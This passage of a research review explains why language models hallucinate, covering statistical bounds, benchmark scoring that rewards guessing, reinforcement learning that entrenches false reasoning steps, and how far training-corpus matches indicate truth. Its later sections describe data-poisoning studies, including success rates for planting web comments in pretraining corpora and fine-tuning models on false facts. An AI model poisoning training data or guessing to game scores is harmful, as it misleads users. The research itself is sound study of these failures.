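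Kalai and colleagues reply that their version needs only the weaker measure c, and that pretraining should keep c small. If the model gives too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by the same factor and lowering the others to compensate would reduce the loss. c equals the rate at which the loss changes with this factor, so it is zero when the loss is at a minimum. Developers stop training before that point, so c is probably not exactly zero, but the adjustment is so simple that training a large model probably achieves most of the benefit.

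Another objection is that a model could give up calibration, and Kalai and colleagues agree. A program that answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. They therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. Kalai's co-author Vempala argues in a talk, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), that post-training destroys calibration, but that tests rewarding guesses keep models from saying "I don't know" when they should.

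*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) argues that the essential condition for hallucination is innovation rather than calibration. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and the total probability it gives them is its innovation rate. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training statements are assumed to be true. Das and Srivastava also prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates will hallucinate.

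The intuition is that a model has two ways to distribute probability over unseen statements, and both fail. If it spreads the probability widely, most of it lands on falsehoods, because most unseen statements are false. If it concentrates the probability on a few statements, it has no way to pick the true ones. In numbers, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

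K is the largest possible number of true statements, and U is the number of unseen statements. If there are a thousand unseen statements for each true one and δ is 0.05, at least 98 per cent of what the model innovates is false. The formula does not include calibration, which only explains why a pretrained model would innovate at all, since a calibrated model must give some probability to the true statements missing from the corpus.

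The result depends heavily on an assumption that Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is wrong where a model can generalise. For example, a model that correctly adds two numbers it never saw together produces an unseen statement that is true. The result therefore applies to arbitrary facts and doesn't show that every new statement is suspect. Das and Srivastava also point out that in this framework a statement counts as true only if the source of the training data could have contained it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

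Das and Srivastava trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and compared the share of new statements with the share that human and AI judges rejected. The two shares rose and fell together. However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment is inconclusive. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relation holds for modern language models, and add that feedback on outputs might reduce hallucination without reducing innovation.

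### Weak recall and educated guesses

In the statistical argument, a fact is either seen or unseen, but real models' recall declines gradually as facts become rarer. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is public but seldom mentioned. Each gave a different, incorrect title and year. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

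For many rare facts, a model can guess better than chance. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an Ethiopian name leads a model to answer "Addis Ababa." Such patterns make the facts less arbitrary, so the true error rate can be lower than an estimate based on the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about people who eat the same lunch every day. But users may find an educated guess harder to catch than a random one, because it fits what they already know about the person.

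Guesses can also be biased towards common answers. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, describes asking Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for. One answer was the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, a well-known utility whose initials are PG&E. Another was the "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist.

### When a stronger association wins

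A model can also give a wrong answer even when it has learned the fact it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. In one example, the model has to choose whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the important modern physicist who did not come up with special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may still choose Einstein because so much text connects him with relativity.

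Hu and colleagues tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search. When the test gave only the candidates' names, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent. In many cases, the model chose the wrong scientist even though it correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts.

The same happened with everyday choices. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. This is presumably because short distances and walking so often appear together in text. On 500 questions of this type, Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

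The results show that missing knowledge can't explain all such errors. They are weaker evidence that the errors occur because the wrong association was more frequent in pretraining. The developers of these models do not publish their training data, so Hu and colleagues could not count how often each association occurs in it. Their mathematical model also assumes that the question's wording does not favour the right candidate, a strong assumption when the question contains the deciding fact. Difficulty with the word "not" could explain some of the errors in examples like Einstein's.

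### Accounts of things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked 23 models about things for which no supporting document should exist. They made up 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They used infini-gram to search for each in Dolma, a public corpus of 3.4 billion documents, and kept only those without an exact match. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response declined to answer, and they counted every response that did not as a hallucination.

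The percentage of hallucinated answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The table gives this percentage for three of the models on a subset of about 1,000 terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

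Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest models in the test, seldom said that an invented term existed when asked directly. But when asked what such a term meant, it gave an explanation four times in ten. Kalai and Vempala offer a likely reason in discussing a sentence that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists, and real writers hardly ever start a sentence like this and then admit they have no idea. A question about what a term means likewise presupposes that the term exists, and in the training corpus an explanation usually follows such a question.

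Some answers were detailed. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 said North Tarrytown, New York, and gave another name for the disaster. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer, and 17 per cent of them still contained false information about something related.

The models treated invented things much like rare real ones, those with at most 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare things, but only 0.31 with the rate for common things. This fits the statistical argument, in which a fact the corpus states once is hardly easier to recognise than one it never states.

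The percentages should be read with caution. A term that is absent from Dolma may still exist. A web search suggested that 4.6 per cent of those checked do, but removing them did not change the findings. Some models replaced an invented term with a similar real one without saying so and described that instead, which is a different mistake from inventing a description. The models that declined most often also tended to decline more often when asked about real things. All the models had been post-trained, so the rates do not measure the effect of pretraining alone.

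### What a corpus without errors would change

All of these mechanisms would remain even if the corpus contained no false statements. The 2024 and 2025 bounds assume such a corpus. The associations that mislead models are true. Einstein did formulate special relativity, and most short trips are better made on foot. Dolma contained no documents, true or false, that matched the invented terms in PhantomBench.

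The experiments of Miao and Kearns suggest that stating rare facts more often in the training data would help models get them right. It would not help where a model has already learned the fact but a stronger association overrides it. Removing false documents would mainly prevent a different kind of error, in which the model repeats a falsehood that its training data does support.

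## What does later training add to unsupported claims?

Post-training corrects some of the errors that pretraining leaves in a model. Kalai and colleagues note, for example, that training on human preferences leads models to repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But post-training can also encourage a model to guess and teach it false statements that appear nowhere in the pretraining data.

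### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models, usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model's guess at someone's birthday has a 25 per cent chance of being right. The expected score for guessing is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

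A penalty for errors changes this. If the model is right with probability q and a wrong answer costs L points, then

expected score of guessing = q − (1 − q) × L

This is positive only if q > L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Guessing at 25% confidence | "I don't know" |
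|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −2.00 | 0 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −6.50 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader with a ten-point scale. Under the grader's instructions, an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some false statements gets 5 or 6.

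A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), illustrates the problem using two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2 per cent, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

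Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores shape models because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much hallucination results from these choices. The incentive is more direct in reinforcement learning, where a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else also favors guessing over admitting uncertainty.

### Putting the penalty in the question

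Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some school and university entrance exams do, and the model could then answer or abstain. The 2026 version of their paper calls this an open rubric.

It reports a February 2026 test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A simple safeguard asked each model the same question twice and gave an answer only if the model judged its two responses consistent. This cut errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models (GPT-5 fell from 49 to 42 per cent), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30. Stating the penalty also helped by itself. Without the safeguard,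 GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question stated the penalty, but would have scored 0.05 if it had not. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, worse than a program that always replies "I don't know".

The paper acknowledges that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

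### What developers and testers have tried since

One prominent leaderboard now uses a test of factual knowledge, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that scores a wrong answer below a refusal to answer. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets a net score of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. This implies that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right.

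Artificial Analysis also counts this behaviour in its headline index of model ability. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test makes up 10 per cent of the index. Another 5 per cent depends on the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Suppose a model knows 60 per cent of the answers and has a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guessed every time instead of declining to answer, its accuracy would rise to 70 per cent, which would add one point on an index of 100. But its hallucination rate would rise from 0 to 100 per cent, which would subtract five points, so guessing would lower its score by four points overall.

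Training a model to obey a stated threshold has been harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. That attempt used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, the right ones get a weight of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The division cancels the effect of the penalty's size, so the model has little chance to learn what the threshold means.

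He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 68 to 81 per cent. This is real progress, though still short of the 90 per cent target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target. He and colleagues suggest that confidence control helps less there because errors more often come from missing knowledge. This shortfall matters because users most need a model to decline when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

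Other methods avoid training the model on confidence thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for stating an accurate confidence with each answer, and a separate rule withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and states the scoring rule in the prompt.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

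Supervised fine-tuning can increase hallucination even if every example is true. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it can make it hallucinate about facts it already knew. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the hallucination rate may fall at first and rise later in training.

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on a thousand questions about the birthdays of obscure people, each with the correct date, which the model didn't know before. Besides the dates, the model may learn to give a date whether or not it knows the right one, and then to guess on other questions too. If it gives a false answer for this reason, the examples that caused the answer would neither match nor support it.

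*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) reviews later work that also found that unfamiliar examples can increase hallucination. Researchers responded with methods that train a model on its own answers and favour the factual ones, so that it doesn't have to imitate answers containing facts it doesn't know. But a model's own text can also contain falsehoods, and Atmakuru and Goyal tested what happens when training rewards those falsehoods.

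### False statements inside successful reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a program checks only the final answer. If the answer is right, the update makes the whole attempt more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. In an example from Atmakuru and Goyal, the reward reinforces an attempt in which a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres high, retracts both statements, and ends with the correct answer, "Mount Everest".

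This kind of reasoning suits mathematics, where trying and abandoning wrong paths helps find the solution, but recalling a fact doesn't require such a search.

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set came from QuALITY, which has questions about stories and articles, and the other from TriviaQA, which has general knowledge questions. Before the QuALITY questions, the models were trained on the stories and articles in extra pretraining. The models made eight attempts at each question. From an attempt that answered correctly, GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement, checked against the story or the web, and turned it into a multiple-choice question. In the Everest example, the question would be where the mountain is, and "Arizona" would be the one of four options marked correct.

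They put these questions to copies of the model saved during training. The memorisation score is

average share of false statements chosen after the update − share chosen just before it

On TriviaQA, for instance, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the false statement 41.2 per cent of the time before the update and 44.9 per cent afterwards, so its score is 3.7 points. The table gives averages over the six models.

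| Where the false statement came from | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a right final answer, which training rewarded | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Questions left out of training | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Attempts with a wrong final answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Across both datasets, recall of falsehoods rose by 4.83 points when the final answer had earned a reward and by 0.17 points when it had not. A general drift towards the model's own statements is therefore unlikely to explain the larger increase.

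Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to its score. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by 0.08 points on average, and by at most 0.18 for any model. In hand checks, 87 per cent of the "retracted" labels and 91 per cent of the others were correct, so mislabelling is unlikely to hide a large difference. The update still makes the false sentence more likely, even when the reasoning later retracts it.

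The effect was strongest for hard questions, possibly because of how GRPO weights successful attempts. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, GRPO gives it a weight of 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each success when seven succeed. GRPO may therefore reinforce a falsehood in the only successful attempt about seven times as much as a falsehood in one of seven successful attempts.

Models largely kept the falsehoods through a second round of training. A penalty for moving too far from the original model lowered the score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points, and training with PPO instead of GRPO gave similar results. When "None of the above" replaced one of the other options, models chose it less often after the update, by 7.23 points on average.

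Grading each sentence of the reasoning might help, but it would take a lot of resources for long texts. Atmakuru and Goyal also warn that penalising every false statement, even a retracted one, could discourage the exploration that makes reasoning useful in mathematics.

### What the multiple-choice test can measure

A model that chooses a false statement from a list may not produce it in an ordinary answer. Atmakuru and Goyal use the test only to detect change, and do not treat its percentages as rates of hallucination. The percentages started high, between 61 and 80 per cent on QuALITY, which is unsurprising because the models had just written the statements themselves.

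Most of the questions also offered no true option. The truth was among the options in only 39 of 200 questions sampled from TriviaQA, and in none of those sampled from QuALITY. A model could thus come to prefer one falsehood over three others without losing the correct fact. The results on the 39 questions are more worrying, because over one round of training the model went from choosing the truth on 27 of them to 15, and from choosing its own falsehood on 8 to 14. But 39 questions is a very small sample.

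The probability the models gave to the false statement itself, following the original question, rose sharply after the rewarded update and stayed higher. This second measure doesn't depend on the options and is closer to free writing, but it still doesn't show how often a user would see the falsehood.

The training also raised accuracy on new questions, as intended, by about 9 points for QuALITY and 3 for TriviaQA after two rounds. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make some falsehoods more likely, but not that it makes models less accurate overall.

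### Tracing text that the model wrote itself

A model is trained partly on text that it wrote itself during training. A search of the published web corpus will not find that text unless a web page happens to use the same words. The text may also have no outside author whose reliability a user could judge. Publishing the questions and correct answers used in reinforcement learning would not help either, because the false statements are in the model's attempts at those questions.

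To make this text traceable, developers would have to save every attempt together with:

- the question and the complete reasoning, including retracted statements;
- the training step, and the version of the model that wrote the attempt;
- the reward, how the grader arrived at it, and the rewards of the other attempts at the same question;
- whether the attempt went into an update, and with what weight.

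The model's attempts in an experiment like the one on TriviaQA are easy to store. Eight attempts at each of 3,609 questions, with at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, come to less than 30 million tokens per round. Commercial training runs would produce far more.

The record must include the rewards because a match alone would not show how training affected the sentence. The same false sentence could appear in a successful attempt, which made it more likely, or in a failed one, which made it less likely. Either way, the sentence would not be evidence for the claim, since it is only the model's own earlier statement.

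Even with a complete record, the influence of an attempt would be harder to define than that of a web page. Removing a web page from the corpus leaves the other pages unchanged, but removing an attempt changes the model slightly, so it would write different attempts at later questions. A researcher would have to decide whether to keep the later attempts fixed or let the model write them again, and that choice could change the answer about what caused a claim.

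## What does a match, or its absence, say about truth?

A match is evidence for a claim only if true claims have matches more often than false ones do. How much a match counts depends on how big that difference is.

### The weight of a match

In an invented example, a model's answers contain 1,000 claims, of which 90 per cent are true. The training corpus contains a match for 60 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones.

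| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| False claims | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All claims | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Of the 560 claims with a match, 540 (about 96 per cent) are true. Of the 440 without one, 360 (about 82 per cent) are true. Since 90 per cent of all the claims are true, a match raises the chance that a claim is true by about 6 percentage points, and the lack of one lowers it by about 8. Most claims without a match are still true, but they include 80 of the 100 false claims.

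The same calculation is shorter in odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after a match = odds before × (share of true claims with a match / share of false claims with a match)

Here the odds before the search are 9 to 1. The ratio, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a match, so a match raises the odds to 27 to 1. For a missing match, the ratio is that of the shares without a match, 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the odds fall to 4.5 to 1.

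The result also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. If a user thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, the same match raises the chance that it is true from 50 to 75 per cent, and a missing match lowers it to 33 per cent. People mostly check claims they already doubt, so these figures may be closer to practice than 96 and 82 per cent.

### When many people repeat a falsehood

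The share of false claims that have a match, for which we invented the figure of 20 per cent, must vary with the kind of claim. If a model makes up a birthday for an obscure person, the corpus will seldom contain the same false statement, but a popular misconception may match thousands of pages. The next table changes only this share and keeps the other invented figures.

| False claims with a match | Chance of truth after a match | Chance of truth without a match |
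|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 79% |
| 20% | 96% | 82% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 87% | 95% |

At 60 per cent, a search is useless because true and false claims match equally often. Above that, a match counts slightly against the claim. This could happen with myths, because people often repeat them and few write down the less interesting truth. TruthfulQA, a test that Bang and colleagues describe, has 817 questions, mostly about misconceptions that a model may have learned from human writing. For questions like these, the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the upper ones.

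Training may not filter out such falsehoods. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the experiment could have generated. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent.

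When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59 per cent, so it somewhat preferred the truth. When they all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 49 per cent and showed no such preference. With a false rule of a different design, the model did prefer the truth, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. If the result carries over to ordinary text, text search would be less useful for checking claims, because people who repeat a myth all say much the same thing. A model would learn the myth easily, and a search would find plenty of matches for it.

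### How often false statements pass a corpus check

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for one loose kind of match. Its program flags any sentence linking two names that never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2. In one example, the model named Anna Żuławski as the mother of the film director Xawery Żuławski. The two names never occur together, and his mother is Małgorzata Braunek.

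The researchers took wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and had another model mark the false sentences in them. The program flagged 52 per cent of 183 false sentences from one set of questions and 47 per cent of 202 from another. For most of the sentences it missed, the two names occurred together in the corpus, but with a different relation from the one OLMo 2 had stated.

Min and colleagues' figures give only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio, because they do not report how many true sentences pass. If all of them did, passing would multiply the odds that a sentence is true by 1/0.48, or about 2.1. That would raise a 90 per cent chance of truth to 95 per cent.

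A stricter version of the program also searches for the two names and the relation as one exact phrase. It flagged 81 and 77 per cent of the false sentences, so about one in five still passed, close to the invented figure of 20 per cent. It probably flags many true sentences too, since people can express the same relation in many ways. The program searches for outside documents whenever it flags a sentence, and the stricter version did so 39 to 51 per cent more often.

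### Do word counts predict errors?

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether an even simpler signal could predict which answers were wrong. They counted how often short token sequences from the questions and answers occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models, excluding books.

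They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher on the signal than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. A match in the first invented example would score 0.70, because only the true claim has a match in 48 per cent of such pairs and the two claims tie in 44 per cent.

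On two sets of general knowledge questions, the model was slightly more likely to answer correctly when the question had more common wording, but wording scored only about 0.6 as a predictor of errors. On a third set, where the model had to find the answer in a passage, wording had no measurable effect. The probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer predicted errors better on all three sets.

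Counts for the answers followed a less regular pattern. Very common answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorised or formulaic text. Answers below a certain frequency tended to be real names and were more often right. A user who trusted answers with many matches would therefore sometimes trust those most likely to be wrong.

Combining word counts with the model's probabilities helped a little. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. These are the results for a small decision tree:

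| Questions | Probabilities alone | With word counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA (answers in a passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |

The large gain on NQ-Open is less impressive than it looks. A single cut-off on the model's probabilities scored 64.2 per cent there, and the results varied widely between runs. One branch of the tree with word counts picked out 57 wrong answers, but every example shown from that branch is just "Q:", a formatting fault that any reader would notice.

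### Why a missing match is ordinary

Even a very large corpus lacks many short sequences found in ordinary questions. In NQ-Open, 21 per cent of four-token sequences and 44 per cent of five-token sequences never occur in the RedPajama corpus. One missing sequence, "asked king to send him", is not obscure. For CoQA, the shares are 9 and 25 per cent.

Most claims are longer than five tokens, so a search for the exact wording of a whole claim will usually fail even if the claim is true. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 per cent of true claims and 2 per cent of false ones have an exact match. Finding a match would raise the chance that the claim is true from 90 to 98 per cent, while finding none would lower it only to 89 per cent. Searching for shorter pieces of the claim produces more matches, but each is weaker evidence about whether the claim is true.

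Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested whether a model's most confident passages are copies of its training text. They used Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its public training corpus, the Pile. They had Pythia continue extracts from Wikipedia articles about cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics, then looked for runs in which it had given every token a probability of at least 0.9. Such runs have low perplexity, since the perplexity of a token is 1 divided by its probability.

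They cut these runs into 4,701 overlapping sequences of six tokens and searched the Pile for each. Only 41 per cent had an exact match. The share was lowest for nuclear physics, at 25 per cent, and highest for drugs, at 67 per cent, because long drug names recur throughout the medical literature. About a fifth of all sequences had 1 to 49 matches, few enough for a person to read.

The true share of sequences with a match may be higher, because the search index split text into tokens differently from the model and could have missed some matches. But 21 per cent of the sequences repeated wording from the prompt, and some prompts came from the Pile itself. The experiment shows that a model can be almost certain of its next words without having seen that exact wording. It doesn't show whether confident text without a match is less reliable, because the researchers did not check whether the statements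 were true.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A user who finds no match might ask the model how sure it is. The number it gives is generated text and may differ from the token probabilities that Zhang and colleagues used. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used a method they call TracVC to investigate whether such numbers are influenced more by training text about the subject or by text that only discusses confidence.

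The method works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question and then states the probability that its answer is correct.
2. A BM25 search finds ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability and the number stated.
3. A variant of TracIn estimates how much each text influenced the stated number.
4. The program compares every text about the subject with every text about confidence and counts which had more influence.

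The score is the number of comparisons won by texts about the subject, divided by the number won by texts about confidence. Over five sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 1.42, an older OLMo of the same size scored 1.16, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.78. This means texts about the subject won 59, 54 and 44 per cent of the comparisons, respectively. The largest model seems to have learned how to sound sure partly from irrelevant text.

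The evidence for this is thin. Average influence scores showed the opposite pattern for the largest model, and each test considered only 20 candidate texts from pretraining or post-training. For pretraining, the researchers searched version 1.7 of Dolma, whereas Min and colleagues list a later collection as OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. Still, none of the three scores is high enough for a user to infer what the training data contains from a model's stated confidence.

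### How a matching document can mislead

A matching document may be wrong, or may use the words for something else. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to write Python programs and checked each package the programs used against the official Python Package Index. The names of packages that the models had apparently made up often appeared verbatim in public pretraining corpora, so searching for them there would have seemed to confirm that the packages were real.

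The same study found a different problem with questions about where US senators had studied. When the model gave a wrong answer, the correct information was often in the corpus. A user who searches only for the model's answer could miss it, so it helps to search for the senator's name as well.

A document can also contain a statement without endorsing it, as in a novel or a newspaper correction. The short excerpt that OLMoTrace shows at first may omit the words that identify the text as fiction or a quotation.

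Such a warning also doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the text will treat its claims as false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each of a range of false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one version, every document opened with a notice that its contents were false. The notice had little or no effect on how far the model adopted plausible falsehoods. It reduced adoption only of absurd ones, such as a false law of gravity. Yet when asked directly, the models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy. A single novel would have far less effect than 40,000 documents written to teach one claim.

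Outdated pages also mislead, even though they were correct when written. A page that calls the Tokyo Games the latest Summer Olympics was correct until 2024, and readers can tell that it is outdated only from its date.

Finally, many matches may go back to one source. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 9 to 1 of being true, and each independent source that states it triples them. Two such sources raise the odds to 81 to 1, or a chance of 98.8 per cent. If the second source copied the first, the odds stay at 27 to 1. A list of matches does not show whether the sources are independent. News agency reports and encyclopedia articles are copied especially often, so identical wording across several pages is a reason to suspect a common origin.

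Language models are not a reliable fix for this, because they can also treat repetition as agreement. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes prompts containing one table from a civil registry and two copies of a contradictory table from a social media user. Repeating a source made models more likely to follow it. Telling Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the bias but did not remove it. These tests repeated text in a prompt, and repetition in training data may have a different effect.

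### False documents in training data

People can also plant false documents deliberately. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on somebody else's web page would end up in a pretraining corpus. They simulated the comments and posted nothing on live sites. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. Of the comments they inserted there, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those also passed the filters used for Olmo 3's training data:

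0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a random page would succeed about 0.13 per cent of the time, which is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same training data (0.067 per cent). This makes the address of a matching page a less reliable guide for users, because the page may belong to a reputable newspaper while the matching sentence comes from an anonymous comment below the article.

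Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing small amounts of such material. The models came to favour one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. Later instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. The experiment measured preferences, not the accuracy of factual answers.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight existing models further training on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each fact. Afterwards, the models rated the false capital above the true one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. A user who searched that training data for the models' answer would find 1,000 false statements that matched it.

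The false answer carried over only partly to other tasks. In a game, a fixed program asked each model yes-or-no questions and used the replies to pick the capital from eight cities. The program picked the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of games, compared with 0.3 to 6.9 per cent for models trained on true statements.

Tian and Rizoiu then used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

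Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the figure 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. In another test, the researchers combined the correct figure, 24, with the false wording about arson arrests, and 58 per cent of the answers repeated the claim of arrests. A user who searched for "24 people" would find the correct figure in the police report and might take it as support for the false claim about arrests. A user who searched for "13 people were arrested for arson" would probably find no match, even though the model had learned the story from the posts.

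## Can an answer have no identifiable source?

The Facebook posts about the bushfires changed a model's answers as a group, but perhaps no single post was responsible for any one answer. The computer scientist Zheng Dai makes a similar argument about AI-generated images in *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's account of research done there. If removing an item from the training data leaves the output unchanged, that item did not affect the output. If this is true of each item when it alone is removed, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them.

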